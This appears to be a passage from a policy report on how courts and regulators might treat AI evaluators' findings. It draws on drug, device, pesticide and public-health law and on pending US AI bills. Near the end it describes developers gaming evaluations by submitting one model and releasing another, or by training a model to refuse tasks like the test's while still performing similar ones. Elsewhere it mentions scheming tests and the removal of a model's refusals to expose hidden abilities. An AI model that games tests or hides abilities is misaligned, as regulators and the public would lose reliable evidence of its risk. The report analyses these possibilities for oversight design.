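| *Lohr* | Compared the device with others on sale | Yes |
| *Riegel* | Reviewed the device's safety in full | Mostly not |
| *Levine* | Approved the label without much attention to the risk in dispute | Yes |
| *Durnell* (2026) | Repeatedly assessed the risk in dispute | Not for a missing cancer warning |

More thorough reviews generally have greater legal effect, but the wording of the statute matters too. Congress wrote a restriction on state requirements into the law on devices but never enacted an equivalent for prescription drugs. It also matters how closely the review examined the particular danger. A trial judge found that neither Wyeth nor the FDA had given "more than passing attention" to the method of injection that injured Levine, although there had been at least 20 similar amputations.

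In *Monsanto v. Durnell*, by contrast, the Supreme Court ruled seven to two in June 2026 that federal pesticide law barred a state failure-to-warn claim. John Durnell blamed the weedkiller Roundup for his cancer, and a Missouri jury had awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. Pesticide law restricts state requirements much as device law does. According to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Holds FIFRA Preempts State Law Failure-to-Warn Claims* (2026), the Court distinguished an earlier case in which it had allowed claims about a pesticide's effectiveness, because the Environmental Protection Agency had never reviewed those claims but had repeatedly examined whether Roundup's main ingredient causes cancer. Hjelmaas, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, expects companies in other industries to use the decision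 wherever a statute combines federal approval with similar wording.

In *Riegel*, Justice Antonin Scalia gave the main argument for blocking lawsuits, which is that the FDA weighs a device's dangers against the lives it saves, whereas a jury sees only the injured patient. This is a good reason to prefer the agency's judgement about a danger it has examined. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, quoted a former FDA chief counsel who said that even the most thorough regulation may fail to identify a product's problems. If the FDA misses a danger and lawsuits are blocked, injured patients may get no compensation.

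Congress could write a similar restriction into an AI statute. These cases suggest that the statute's protection, like a private certificate's, should cover only dangers that someone has specifically examined.

Clearance also shows how an exemption can become the usual route to market. Between the 1976 law and 1983, manufacturers brought roughly 1,100 new devices in the highest-risk class to market. Nearly 1,000 of them avoided full review because they were equivalent to older devices. The EU's Code of Practice lets a developer skip outside evaluation of an AI model that is similar to one already shown to be safe. Unless the AI Office interprets "similar" strictly, developers could come to rely on this exemption for most models.

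### The implants that a European certifier passed

European governments leave much of this work to private companies called notified bodies, which certify medical devices before sale. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose and paid a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, to certify its breast implants from 1997. PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its paperwork. TÜV inspected the factory several times, but it announced its visits in advance and PIP's staff hid the evidence. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had the implants.

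PIP went bankrupt, so women sued its certifier, TÜV. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued in the German courts that TÜV would have discovered the fraud by examining PIP's delivery notes and invoices. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or check business records. It had to investigate only once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. National law would determine whether it owed patients compensation. Schmitt lost, but in another case in 2020 Germany's highest civil court held that patients could in principle sue a notified body. A French appeals court found TÜV negligent in 2021.

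A duty to investigate suspicions gives a certifier little reason to look for problems. The EU changed the law in 2017, and the notified bodies that certify medical devices must now test samples and make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years. But manufacturers still choose and pay the notified bodies.

An AI developer could commit a fraud like PIP's by submitting one version of a model for evaluation and releasing another. An evaluator could check for this by recording a digital fingerprint of the model's weights and comparing it with the released version. The developer would have to give a regulator access to its servers, and the check would have to cover the safeguards as well as the weights. This is much easier than detecting a dangerous ability, so a certifier would have little excuse for skipping it.

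### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, called for an FDA-style approval process in October 2026, according to Shibu's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026). *Certified Safe* (2024) had already set out a scheme for approving frontier models and the steps governments should take before introducing one. Executives have proposed other kinds of regulator. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with power to block unsafe models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry-funded body like the one that polices American stockbrokers, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

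Drug companies run most clinical trials themselves, which comparisons between AI and drugs sometimes overlook. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026), for instance, cites clinical trials as an example of an industry that does not leave companies to evaluate their own risks. The FDA's independence lies in its power to set the rules, see the data and refuse approval. Companies' fees pay for much of its drug review, but a company can't choose a more lenient reviewer, as Gujarat's factories could.

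The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, examined FDA-style approval for AI with Carson Ezell in a 2024 paper, *An FDA for AI?* They thought simply copying the FDA's approach would work badly, partly because the product is hard to define and nobody knows enough about the possible harms. A modified form of approval could still work for AI, but the differences between AI and drugs or medical devices affect what an evaluator's finding can support.

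A drug stays the same after approval, and the manufacturer of a fully approved device can't make a change that affects safety without the FDA's permission. But developers of AI models change safeguards and connect models to new tools all the time, and users can retrain a model whose weights are public. The FDA has faced a milder version of this problem with the hundreds of medical devices it has authorised that use AI. It can now approve a plan for future changes, so a manufacturer that stays within the plan needs no new approval. An AI regulator could do the same for routine updates and require new tests if, say, a developer gave a model control of a computer for the first time. For a model with public weights, though, the evaluators would have to test what skilled users could turn it into, because requiring approval later wouldn't stop those users.

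Companies also test a drug for a stated use. A cancer trial might measure how long patients live, and the FDA can approve a dangerous treatment for people who would otherwise die. It allowed a heart pump for children even though fewer than half of those who used it survived. A general-purpose AI model has no single use, and nobody could list all its benefits, let alone measure them before release. An AI regulator would probably do better to test for a few named dangers and leave customers to find out whether the model is useful. Drug approval doesn't cover every use either, because American doctors can prescribe an approved drug for purposes the FDA never assessed.

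The difference in testing methods is larger. A randomised trial measures what happens to people, while benchmarks, like the amyloid measurements in the Aduhelm case, are useful only if they predict the outcome people care about. Researchers can run randomised trials of whether a model helps novices in a laboratory, as Hong and colleagues did, but they can't release a model in randomly chosen countries and compare how many catastrophes occur there and elsewhere.

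Drug companies also have a better incentive to test well for effectiveness, because they need to show a benefit and a sloppy trial makes a real one harder to detect. An AI developer seeking approval needs tests that find no danger, and sloppy tests are more likely to find none. Drug regulators face the same problem with side effects, and they have a partial solution. When companies study whether a new drug disturbs the heart's rhythm, they usually give some volunteers an antibiotic known to disturb it slightly. If the study doesn't detect the antibiotic's effect, its failure to detect one from the new drug is weak evidence that the drug has none. An AI regulator could likewise disregard a test's failure to find a danger if the test also missed that danger in a model known to have it.

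Even good trials miss rare side effects. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a reaction that affects one patient in 10,000, a company would need to test about 30,000 people, far more than most trials include. The FDA therefore relies on reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale, and can withdraw the drug. This works because drugs usually injure people one at a time. The same approach would work for many of AI's harms, such as bad medical advice, but it offers little protection if the first serious failure could be a catastrophe.

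A patient who takes a drug gets the benefit along with most of the risk, and can refuse it, whereas a hospital that loses its records in an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model. A warning label would not have protected the hospital. This is a reason to set a stricter limit on risk than the FDA applies to a drug for a fatal disease. It is also a reason to be more cautious about blocking lawsuits, because bystanders never agreed to rely on the regulator's judgement. Pesticides are a closer comparison than medicines in this respect, since they can harm neighbours and wildlife as well as the people who spray them.

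### Whether the science has to come first

Hassabis would start with voluntary testing and make it compulsory once the tests had proved "effective and robust". Drug regulation developed in nearly the opposite order. In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide without testing its safety. It killed more than 100 people. The law did not require safety tests, and the FDA could seize the product only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

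Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. The first modern randomised trial of a medicine, a British study of streptomycin for tuberculosis, came ten years later. The law required "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" without specifying a method, so the legal standard could rise as the science improved. The FDA's powers were weak at first, because an application took effect automatically if the agency did not object in time.

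In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe, in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the safety data were poor and kept asking for more. At first she was worried about nerve damage, and she had no test showing that the drug caused birth defects. While she waited, doctors abroad discovered that it had severely injured thousands of babies. Putting the burden of proof on the company had protected most Americans from a danger that nobody had yet looked for.

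In 1962 Congress began requiring adequate and well-controlled investigations of drugs, and made companies wait for the FDA's approval before selling them. Randomised trials existed by then but were far from routine, and the FDA did not define the requirement in detail until 1970. Because companies had to run proper trials to sell their drugs, the law helped the science mature. The agency also reviewed about 3,400 products it had allowed onto the market under the old rules and found roughly 1,000 of them ineffective.

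This history is good evidence against waiting for a complete science of evaluation, but it doesn't show that any test is good enough. Feeding the elixir to a few animals would have revealed that it was poisonous. Cybersecurity tests of AI models are already at least that informative, but tests for loss of human control are not. A law that required approval for that danger today would therefore depend much more on officials' judgement.

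The 1962 law also had drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that it had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, with little gain in their quality. Other researchers replied that the decline had started before the law and had also happened in other countries. An AI regulator that relied on poor tests could impose similar delays and prevent less harm.

Congress did not treat the FDA's early reviews as conclusive proof of safety. An early version of the 1938 law would have let injured consumers sue under federal law, but witnesses said this was unnecessary because consumers could already sue under state law, and Congress left those state rights in place. An AI statute could likewise require developers to run the best tests available and still let people sue over harms the tests missed.

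## How have courts reviewed health measures taken under scientific uncertainty?

The FDA can make a company wait while it studies a new drug, but officials facing an epidemic often have to act within days, on evidence that may turn out to be wrong. People who object then ask a court to stop the officials. An agency would be in much the same position if it learned that an AI model already on sale could break into hospital networks.

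### Jacobson's five-dollar fine

In February 1902 smallpox was spreading in Cambridge, Massachusetts. State law let a local board of health require vaccination when the board thought this necessary for public health, and the Cambridge board ordered everyone who had not been successfully vaccinated since March 1897 to be vaccinated. Henning Jacobson refused. At his trial he offered to prove that vaccination quite often caused serious injury and had made him ill as a child, but the judge excluded his evidence, and the court fined him $5. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction, with two justices dissenting.

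Justice John Marshall Harlan acknowledged that some doctors thought vaccination useless or harmful. He wrote that the legislature presumably knew this and had to choose between the two theories, and that it was not a court's job to decide which method would protect the public best. Judges could intervene only if a health law had "no real or substantial relation" to public health or plainly violated constitutional rights.

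In *Jacobson*, Harlan deferred to elected legislators on the method and to the local board on whether the outbreak called for it. He relied on what "everybody knows" about vaccination and a long footnote of statistics, rather than deferring to any particular expert's finding. In an epidemic in the German town of Chemnitz, for example, smallpox infected 1.8 per cent of vaccinated residents and 46 per cent of unvaccinated ones. By the time he wrote, most doctors had supported vaccination for nearly a century. A week-old finding about an AI model lacks such a history, so *Jacobson* is weaker support for an AI regulator than its broad language suggests.

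The opinion also left room for exceptions. Harlan thought it would be "cruel and inhuman" to vaccinate an adult whose health made it dangerous, and he expected courts to protect such a person. Jacobson lost partly because he never offered to show that he was unfit for vaccination in 1902. Similarly, a developer might accept that an emergency order was sensible for most models but show that its own model lacked the dangerous ability. A judge could then exempt that model without rejecting the science behind the order or changing the order for anyone else.

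### Four Covid-19 cases

The Supreme Court decided the main Covid-19 cases on emergency applications, before the lower courts had finished with them.

| Case | Measure | Result | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| *South Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom* (May 2020) | California capped worship at 25% of a building's capacity and 100 people | Cap stayed, 5–4 | Scientific uncertainty, in Chief Justice Roberts's view |
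| *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo* (November 2020) | New York capped worship at 10 or 25 people in the worst-hit areas | Caps blocked, 5–4 | Religious freedom |
| *NFIB v. OSHA* (January 2022) | Large employers had to require vaccination, or weekly tests and masks | Rule blocked, 6–3 | Statutory authority |
| *Biden v. Missouri* (January 2022) | Hospitals and other facilities funded by Medicare or Medicaid had to vaccinate staff | Rule allowed, 5–4 | Statutory authority, then the evidence |

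In *South Bay*, Chief Justice Roberts cited *Jacobson* and wrote that officials' latitude "must be especially broad" when they act amid medical and scientific uncertainty. No other justice joined his opinion, though many lower courts followed it. The dissenters thought the science was irrelevant, because California let supermarkets, offices and factories operate without the 25 per cent cap it placed on attendance at places of worship.

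That argument won six months later, after Justice Amy Coney Barrett had replaced Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg. In the areas with New York's strictest limits, a synagogue could admit 10 people while "essential" businesses could admit any number. The majority acknowledged that the justices were not public health experts. But it held that New York had singled out worship for harsh treatment, so the state had to show that its caps were narrowly tailored to a compelling need. The state failed that test because milder rules were available, such as tying the limit to the size of the building.

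Judges cannot avoid the science simply by comparing how officials treat similar activities, because they first have to decide which activities are similar. The dissenters in the Brooklyn case compared worship with concerts and lectures, where people also sit together indoors for an hour or more and which New York had treated more strictly than worship. The dispute over Fable 5 raised the same difficulty, because a judge would have needed an evaluator's help to decide whether rival models were comparable.

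The two decisions of January 2022 show how little the science can matter. Both rules rested on the same evidence about vaccines. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's rule covered about 84 million workers, and the government expected it to save more than 6,500 lives. The majority did not dispute that figure, but held that Congress had let the agency regulate only workplace dangers, and people could catch Covid-19 anywhere. The agency could probably have issued a narrower rule to protect laboratory staff who worked with the virus, or people in unusually cramped workplaces.

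The health secretary's statute fit his rule better, because it let him set conditions that he found necessary for the health and safety of patients. The majority then reviewed his evidence leniently and found that he had considered the relevant data. It also accepted the approaching winter as a sufficient reason for skipping the usual public comment. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in both majorities. The other seven justices voted for both rules or against both, so the results differed because these two justices treated the statutes differently.

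### A panel whose findings bind insurers

The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of 16 volunteer experts, is an example of an evaluator whose findings are binding. It grades services such as cancer screening on the evidence for them. An "A" means high certainty of substantial net benefit, a "B" means at least moderate certainty of moderate benefit, and an "I" means the evidence is insufficient. The grades were only advice until 2010, when the Affordable Care Act required most private insurers to cover services graded A or B without charging patients. More than 40 services now have those grades, and more than 150 million people rely on the rule, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pink ribbons won’t keep mammograms free. Here's what will* (2026).

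Insurers must cover preventive services that the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force grades highly. Braidwood Management, a Texas wellness company that insured about 70 employees, argued that this gave the task force's members so much power that the president had to appoint them and the Senate had to confirm them. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management, Inc.* (2025). Justice Kavanaugh reasoned that the health secretary supervises the members closely enough to appoint them himself. The secretary can dismiss them at any time, and he has time to block a new grade because it can't bind insurers for at least a year.

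Congress had described the panel as "independent" and, as far as practicable, free of political pressure. Kavanaugh read "independent" mainly as protecting members from undue influence by their own universities, hospitals and professional associations. He wrote that even if the word gave members some protection from the secretary while they formed a recommendation, it did not stop the secretary from reviewing the result. The grades therefore bind insurers but not the secretary. He can't order the panel to award an A, but he could keep replacing members until he found some who would.

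The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has since used much of this power. The panel normally meets three times a year, but after March 2025 it did not meet to consider recommendations until November 2026. The department cancelled one meeting and postponed another without explanation, and a third fell during a government shutdown. Two former leaders said the administration had stopped the panel from publishing a recommendation in favour of self-testing for cervical cancer, according to HealthDay's *RFK Jr. Fires Two Leaders of Major U.S. Health Task Force* (2026).

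In May 2026 Kennedy removed the chair and vice chair of the preventive services task force, which left half its seats empty. He wrote in his letters that he was avoiding "uncertainty that could jeopardize the validity of future Task Force actions" but did not identify the risk (Luhby 2026, *RFK Jr. terminates heads of preventive services task force amid overhaul*). He filled eight seats in September. By then the agency that prepares the task force's evidence reviews had lost about 80 per cent of its staff, according to a letter from 17 senators described in the Los Angeles Times.

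*What's going on with the USPSTF?* (Becker's ASC, 2026) reports that Kennedy has called the panel "lackadaisical and negligent" and that an outside group of doctors and scientists complained in January that its advice lagged far behind the science. Those criticisms could justify new members or more frequent meetings, but they don't explain why the panel went 20 months without considering a recommendation.

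The November meeting went better than critics had feared. AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026), by an association of health researchers, credits the members with asking the right questions. But some members said officials had edited the cervical cancer recommendation and removed references to race and ethnicity. When members asked to send the text out for public comment again, they were told the changes were only editorial. According to a *New York Times* report quoted in Schwitzer's *Kennedy & crew’s chaos, conflicts of interest, mixed messages* (2026), all 16 members now serve under waivers of conflict-of-interest rules, and three of the new members had to sit out the cervical cancer discussion.

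### The vaccine committee in court

Kennedy moved faster against the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. The committee's vaccine recommendations also determine what insurers must cover once the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention adopts them. Kennedy dismissed all 17 members in June 2025 and chose replacements. In January 2026 the government cut the list of vaccines it recommends for all children without going through the committee.

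Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Boston, blocked the cuts, 13 of the appointments and all the new committee's votes on 16 March. *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health*, a newsletter post from Your Local Epidemiologist that welcomed the ruling, sets out the three grounds. Federal laws tie benefits to the committee's recommendations, so officials could not bypass it. The law on advisory committees requires a fair balance of members, and only about six of the 15 had meaningful expertise in vaccines. The government gave no real explanation for abandoning its established process. None of these grounds required Murphy to decide which vaccines a child should have.

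The government appealed only the part of Murphy's ruling about the 13 appointees. At a hearing in October, the First Circuit's chief judge, David Barron, said Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block them, according to the Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). The appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet. Critics of the new Task Force can't simply reuse Murphy's second ground, because Congress exempted that panel from the law on advisory committees.

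The ruling kept the old recommendations in place, but the committee has not met since and so has made no new ones. In August the FDA approved a new flu vaccine from Moderna for people aged 50 and over. If the committee doesn't recommend it by the end of 2026, insurers won't have to cover it until at least January 2029, according to *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked*, UA.News' summary of a *Guardian* report.

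In both schemes, no new duty becomes binding until the experts make a finding, so an official can block new duties by keeping the experts from meeting. An AI law that banned a model only after a government institute found it dangerous would have the same weakness. If the law instead kept every model off the market until the institute cleared it, closing the institute would stop all releases.

Romanik, a former official, argues in *Congress Must Protect the CDC From Politics* that Congress should allow vaccine committee members to be removed only for good cause, and should require a secretary who departs from a formal recommendation to explain why in public. *Braidwood* leaves some room for the first idea, since Kavanaugh cited a case about patent judges who also had that protection but whose decisions a superior could review. The second would let the secretary reject a recommendation only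 with an explanation, which European courts already require of officials who reject scientific advice.

### Rejecting the experts in Europe

Farmers used to put small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin in animal feed to speed up growth. Some scientists feared that this would breed resistant bacteria, and that the resistance would spread to bacteria that infect people, making related medicines useless. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition examined Danish evidence in 1998 and found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, still banned the additive that December. Pfizer, the additive's only manufacturer, challenged the ban in court.

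In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance (now the General Court) upheld a ban on the use of the antibiotic virginiamycin in animal feed. It held that officials can't base a precautionary measure on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning conjecture that hasn't been scientifically verified. But they can act before the risk is fully proven if the data available at the time adequately support the concern.

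The court also held that the committee's opinion did not bind the Council, because experts have scientific legitimacy but no democratic legitimacy or political responsibility. Officials who depart from such an opinion must still explain why, and their reasons must be of at least the same scientific level as the opinion. The Council met this standard by drawing on parts of the committee's analysis and on reports from other national and international bodies.

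Under *Pfizer*, an EU institution that rejects its scientific experts' opinion must explain why, and its reasoning must be of at least the same scientific level as theirs. Suppose the AI Office uses its power to appoint experts and has them test a model against ten defended networks. The model takes over none of them, and the experts conclude that it poses no serious risk. The Commission orders the provider to withdraw it anyway, and the provider sues. No court seems to have reviewed such an order yet, but judges would probably start from *Pfizer*.

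The Commission would lose if it replied only that experts can be wrong and AI is improving quickly. A better reply would be that ten failures in ten attempts are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true success rate as high as 26 per cent (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). That would be a fair criticism of the experts' confidence, but a court might still call the risk hypothetical, because a wide margin of error leaves the danger possible without giving any reason to think it is real. The Commission's position would be much stronger if the model had refused most of the tasks, and another evaluator had trained it to stop refusing and then used it to break into three of the ten networks. The Commission would then have evidence of danger and a technical explanation of why its own experts had missed it.

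*Pfizer* is less useful to someone who thinks the Commission has ignored a danger. If the scientific panel sends an alert and the AI Office does nothing, there may be no decision to challenge, and an outsider would struggle to show a right to sue.

The lawsuit was also slow. The court refused to suspend the ban in 1999 and gave its judgment nearly four years after the Council adopted the ban. An AI model would be obsolete by then, so for most providers the decision whether to suspend an order against the model would effectively settle the case.

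### When most scientists disagree

Officials sometimes want to act on a view that most scientists reject. The EU has long banned beef from cattle treated with certain growth hormones, and it lost a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1998 because it had no adequate risk assessment. The United States and Canada then imposed retaliatory tariffs. The EU commissioned new studies, passed a revised ban in 2003 and argued that the tariffs should end. In 2008, a WTO panel consulted its own experts and rejected the EU's scientific case.

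The WTO's Appellate Body overturned that part of the ruling later the same year. It held that the panel should have reviewed the EU's risk assessment instead of deciding for itself what the best science was. It said a reviewer should identify the scientific basis for a measure, then check that it comes from a qualified and respected source, that the reasoning is coherent and objective, and that the results support the measure. The scientific view behind the measure can be a minority one if it has the rigour of reputable science. The Appellate Body could not resolve the remaining scientific questions itself, so it did not find the hormone ban lawful.

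It also criticised the panel's choice of experts. Two of them had helped to prepare the international assessments that the EU was disputing, so the panel was in effect asking them to judge criticism of their own work. A court that wanted independent advice on a disputed METR evaluation should not ask someone who helped write the evaluation. Independent experts may be hard to find in a field with so few evaluators.

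The minority-view rule would help a regulator that acted on evidence of scheming, since researchers disagree about what scheming tests show. The regulator would have to prove that the tests were rigorous, but not that most of the field agreed with it. Judges would have to apply the rigor requirement strictly, because almost any government can find a scientist who supports what it wants to do. Kennedy's vaccine appointees, for example, could also describe themselves as a respectable minority. Rigor is harder to judge in AI, where many important findings appear without peer review and evaluators have few agreed methods.

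### Should judges defer more in an emergency?

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that courts should defer to the government in emergencies. They wrote about terrorism, but their argument applies to other emergencies too. In an emergency the government has to act quickly, often on secret information, and judges know less than usual about whether it is right. Delay does more harm than in normal times, and so does a court order that wrongly stops a useful measure. Posner and Vermeule accept that governments make mistakes, but they doubt that judges can tell which measures are mistaken.

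Lindsay Wiley and Stephen Vladeck argued against "suspending" judicial review during the pandemic in a 2020 article. They said special deference makes sense only if a crisis is short, and nobody knew when this one would end. In their view, ordinary review already leaves room for urgent measures, since judges can take the danger and uncertainty into account. They also thought courts might be the only institution able to resist officials who used a crisis as a pretext.

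In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court accepted the army's judgement that it had to remove Japanese Americans from the West Coast. In 1984 a federal judge threw out Fred Korematsu's conviction after evidence emerged that the government had withheld reports contradicting its claims of a threat. The justices had deferred to the army's expertise without knowing that other government experts disagreed.

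Wiley and Vladeck's argument is stronger, but Posner and Vermeule are right about the first few days of an emergency. Roberts's votes suggest how to combine the two positions. When the church from the *South Bay* case returned to the Supreme Court in February 2021, California had banned indoor worship in most of the state. This time Roberts voted to block the ban, writing that deference, "though broad, has its limits". He still let the state cap attendance at 25 per cent and forbid singing. After almost a year of the pandemic, officials had had time to work out whether a very large church could safely hold anyone.

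A sudden finding about an AI model calls for the same approach. If an evaluator reports that a model can shut down hospital networks, a judge should be slow to lift an order suspending the model in the first week, even if the agency has only one test and a short explanation. By the second month, the agency should have repeated the test, shown the developer the results and considered milder measures. Existing law sets similar deadlines. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration can issue an emergency standard without the usual procedure, but it is supposed to replace it with a permanent one within six months. A restraining order that a federal judge issues without hearing the other side normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it.

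Time alone won't improve the evidence about a suspended model, though. During the pandemic, officials and judges received new figures on infections and deaths every day, whatever the courts did. A suspended model produces no incidents because nobody can use it, so the agency could return after two months knowing no more than it did at the start. A judge who leaves an emergency order in place should therefore ask what tests the agency will run and when it will have the results.

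Courts should also examine motive more closely when an order targets one developer than when a rule covers everyone. A general rule affects many voters, who can turn against officials they think have gone too far. A single AI company lacks that protection, and officials may have other quarrels with it, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. Even in the first week, a judge can check for such a motive by comparing dates, as Lin did, without delaying the tests.

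## Should evaluators' findings bind developers' release decisions?

None of the main American proposals would let an evaluator's finding block a release by itself. Some would require the developer to respond to the finding, others would let an official or a judge stop the model afterwards, and the White House prefers to keep testing voluntary. A permanent veto would give evaluators more power than their tests can justify. But a qualified evaluator's finding of risk could reasonably delay a release for a few weeks while others check the finding.

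### Permission to release

The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would bar anyone from releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations without joining a Department of Energy testing programme, with a fine of at least $1 million a day. At first glance, it resembles a licensing law. Senator Josh Hawley, who introduced the bill with Senator Richard Blumenthal, complained that AI's risks were growing "unchecked and underreported", according to his office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025).

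The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would only require developers to take part in the Department of Energy's evaluations and hand over what the department requested, which could include the model's weights. They could still release a model after a terrible result. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including licensing requirements, so the bill postpones the question of a veto over releases. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) supports the bill as a foundation for later governance. A licensing law would need tighter definitions, because the bill appears to count any behaviour contrary to a designer's instructions as a "loss-of-control scenario", and almost every model occasionally behaves that way.

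The argument for a real veto is that some disasters are irreversible. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique of an OpenAI proposal with the same title, points out that neither publishing a warning nor suing the developer later would undo a catastrophe.

Anthropic comes closer than Hawley and Blumenthal to supporting a veto, even though the veto would apply to its own models. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) argued that governments should ultimately have a way to block or deter dangerous releases, and offered legislators several designs. In one, an agency could bar a developer from releasing more models or, in extreme cases, restrict one already on sale. To prevent abuse, Congress could limit the agency to acting on listed violations, including a missing evaluation or a finding by the developer or its evaluator that a model poses a significant risk of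 catastrophe. The agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk.

In October Anthropic took a draft bill to Congress under which only a federal judge in Washington could halt a model, at the Commerce Department's request, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The danger would have to be imminent and threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Stanciuc's (2026) *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that safety advocates objected that this would make dangerous models harder to stop, and that Anthropic said it would revise the bill.

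### A duty to answer

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release, once it has the staff and expertise. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded, but CAISI could not block the release. OpenAI argues that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise instead of a single gatekeeper. The proposal is stricter than OpenAI's earlier position. According to *Required Evaluations* (2024), by the Commerce Department agency NTIA, OpenAI had argued that voluntary commitments should be enough for testing before release.

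If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that the rule would bind developers least when CAISI had the most work, and suggests a limited extension of the deadline instead. Developers would also help CAISI design the tests, which Khan thinks could give developers lasting influence over what counts as dangerous.

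### Auditors who advise

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan prefer licensed private auditors. Their draft Great American AI Act would have required large developers to hire one, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Transformer notes that developers would not have had to follow the auditor's recommendations.

In July, the two representatives introduced a similar scheme in the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its auditing rules cover developers that have had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. After receiving an auditor's report, a developer would have 14 days to describe its response to the recommendations. The auditor would then have seven days to judge whether that response was enough. The Commerce Department could make some corrections compulsory by rule, but the bill imposes no general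 duty to follow the auditor's recommendations.

Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that this is more flexible than writing detailed technical standards into law. But the auditor would have to judge whether a developer had reduced the risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as a level at which the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is mostly a value judgment, and an auditor has no special expertise in making it.

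### Leaving it voluntary

Business groups argued for voluntary testing in comments to the Commerce Department. TechNet, which represents technology companies, thought requiring outside audits was premature, and others cited the cost and the lack of standards. The US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre estimated that an audit would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. That cost matters little to a company spending $10 billion on AI. The argument about standards is much stronger, since nobody yet knows how often evaluators are wrong when they find no risk.

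A voluntary scheme may become mandatory in practice. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that a scheme most of an industry joins tends to become the standard of care, and that companies that stay out may face informal pressure. IAPS wants the White House framework to set clear expectations for how developers act on findings before they release a model, which would come close to requiring developers to respond to those findings.

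Evaluators have asked for access and openness more than for a veto over releases. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, told the Commerce Department that it could be important to require tests for dangerous abilities. Cotra has called for evaluators to publish more of their evidence, which is also much less than a veto.

| Proposal | Who could stop a release | What would follow a positive finding |
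|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Nobody, if the developer takes part | The department reports the risks to the developer |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Nobody | The developer publishes the finding and its response |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | The developer replies to the auditor; the secretary hears of an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours |
| Anthropic's October draft | A federal judge | The Commerce Department hears of an imminent risk within 72 hours |
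| June executive order | Nobody, under the order | Officials may designate the model as covered |

The next Congress will have other bills to consider. One, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a safety agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would not override more protective state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

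### What developers and evaluators would do

The more a finding can harm a developer, the more reason the developer has to game the test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted fitting about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. An AI developer could similarly train a model to refuse tasks like those in the government's test but still carry out slightly different ones.

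University researchers helped to expose Volkswagen by measuring its cars' emissions on the road. Evaluators could likewise retest models after release, change their tasks often and keep them secret. However, Ropes & Gray notes that because the NSA's criteria are classified, developers may not know in advance whether a model will meet them.

A duty to answer an evaluator's findings weakens the incentive to game a test but doesn't remove it, since a bad published result could still lose the developer customers. Under a voluntary scheme, a developer can refuse the test or allow very little time for it. Anthropic has a good solution, which is to let the agency act if the evaluator lacked the time or access to test properly. A developer would then gain nothing by withholding either.

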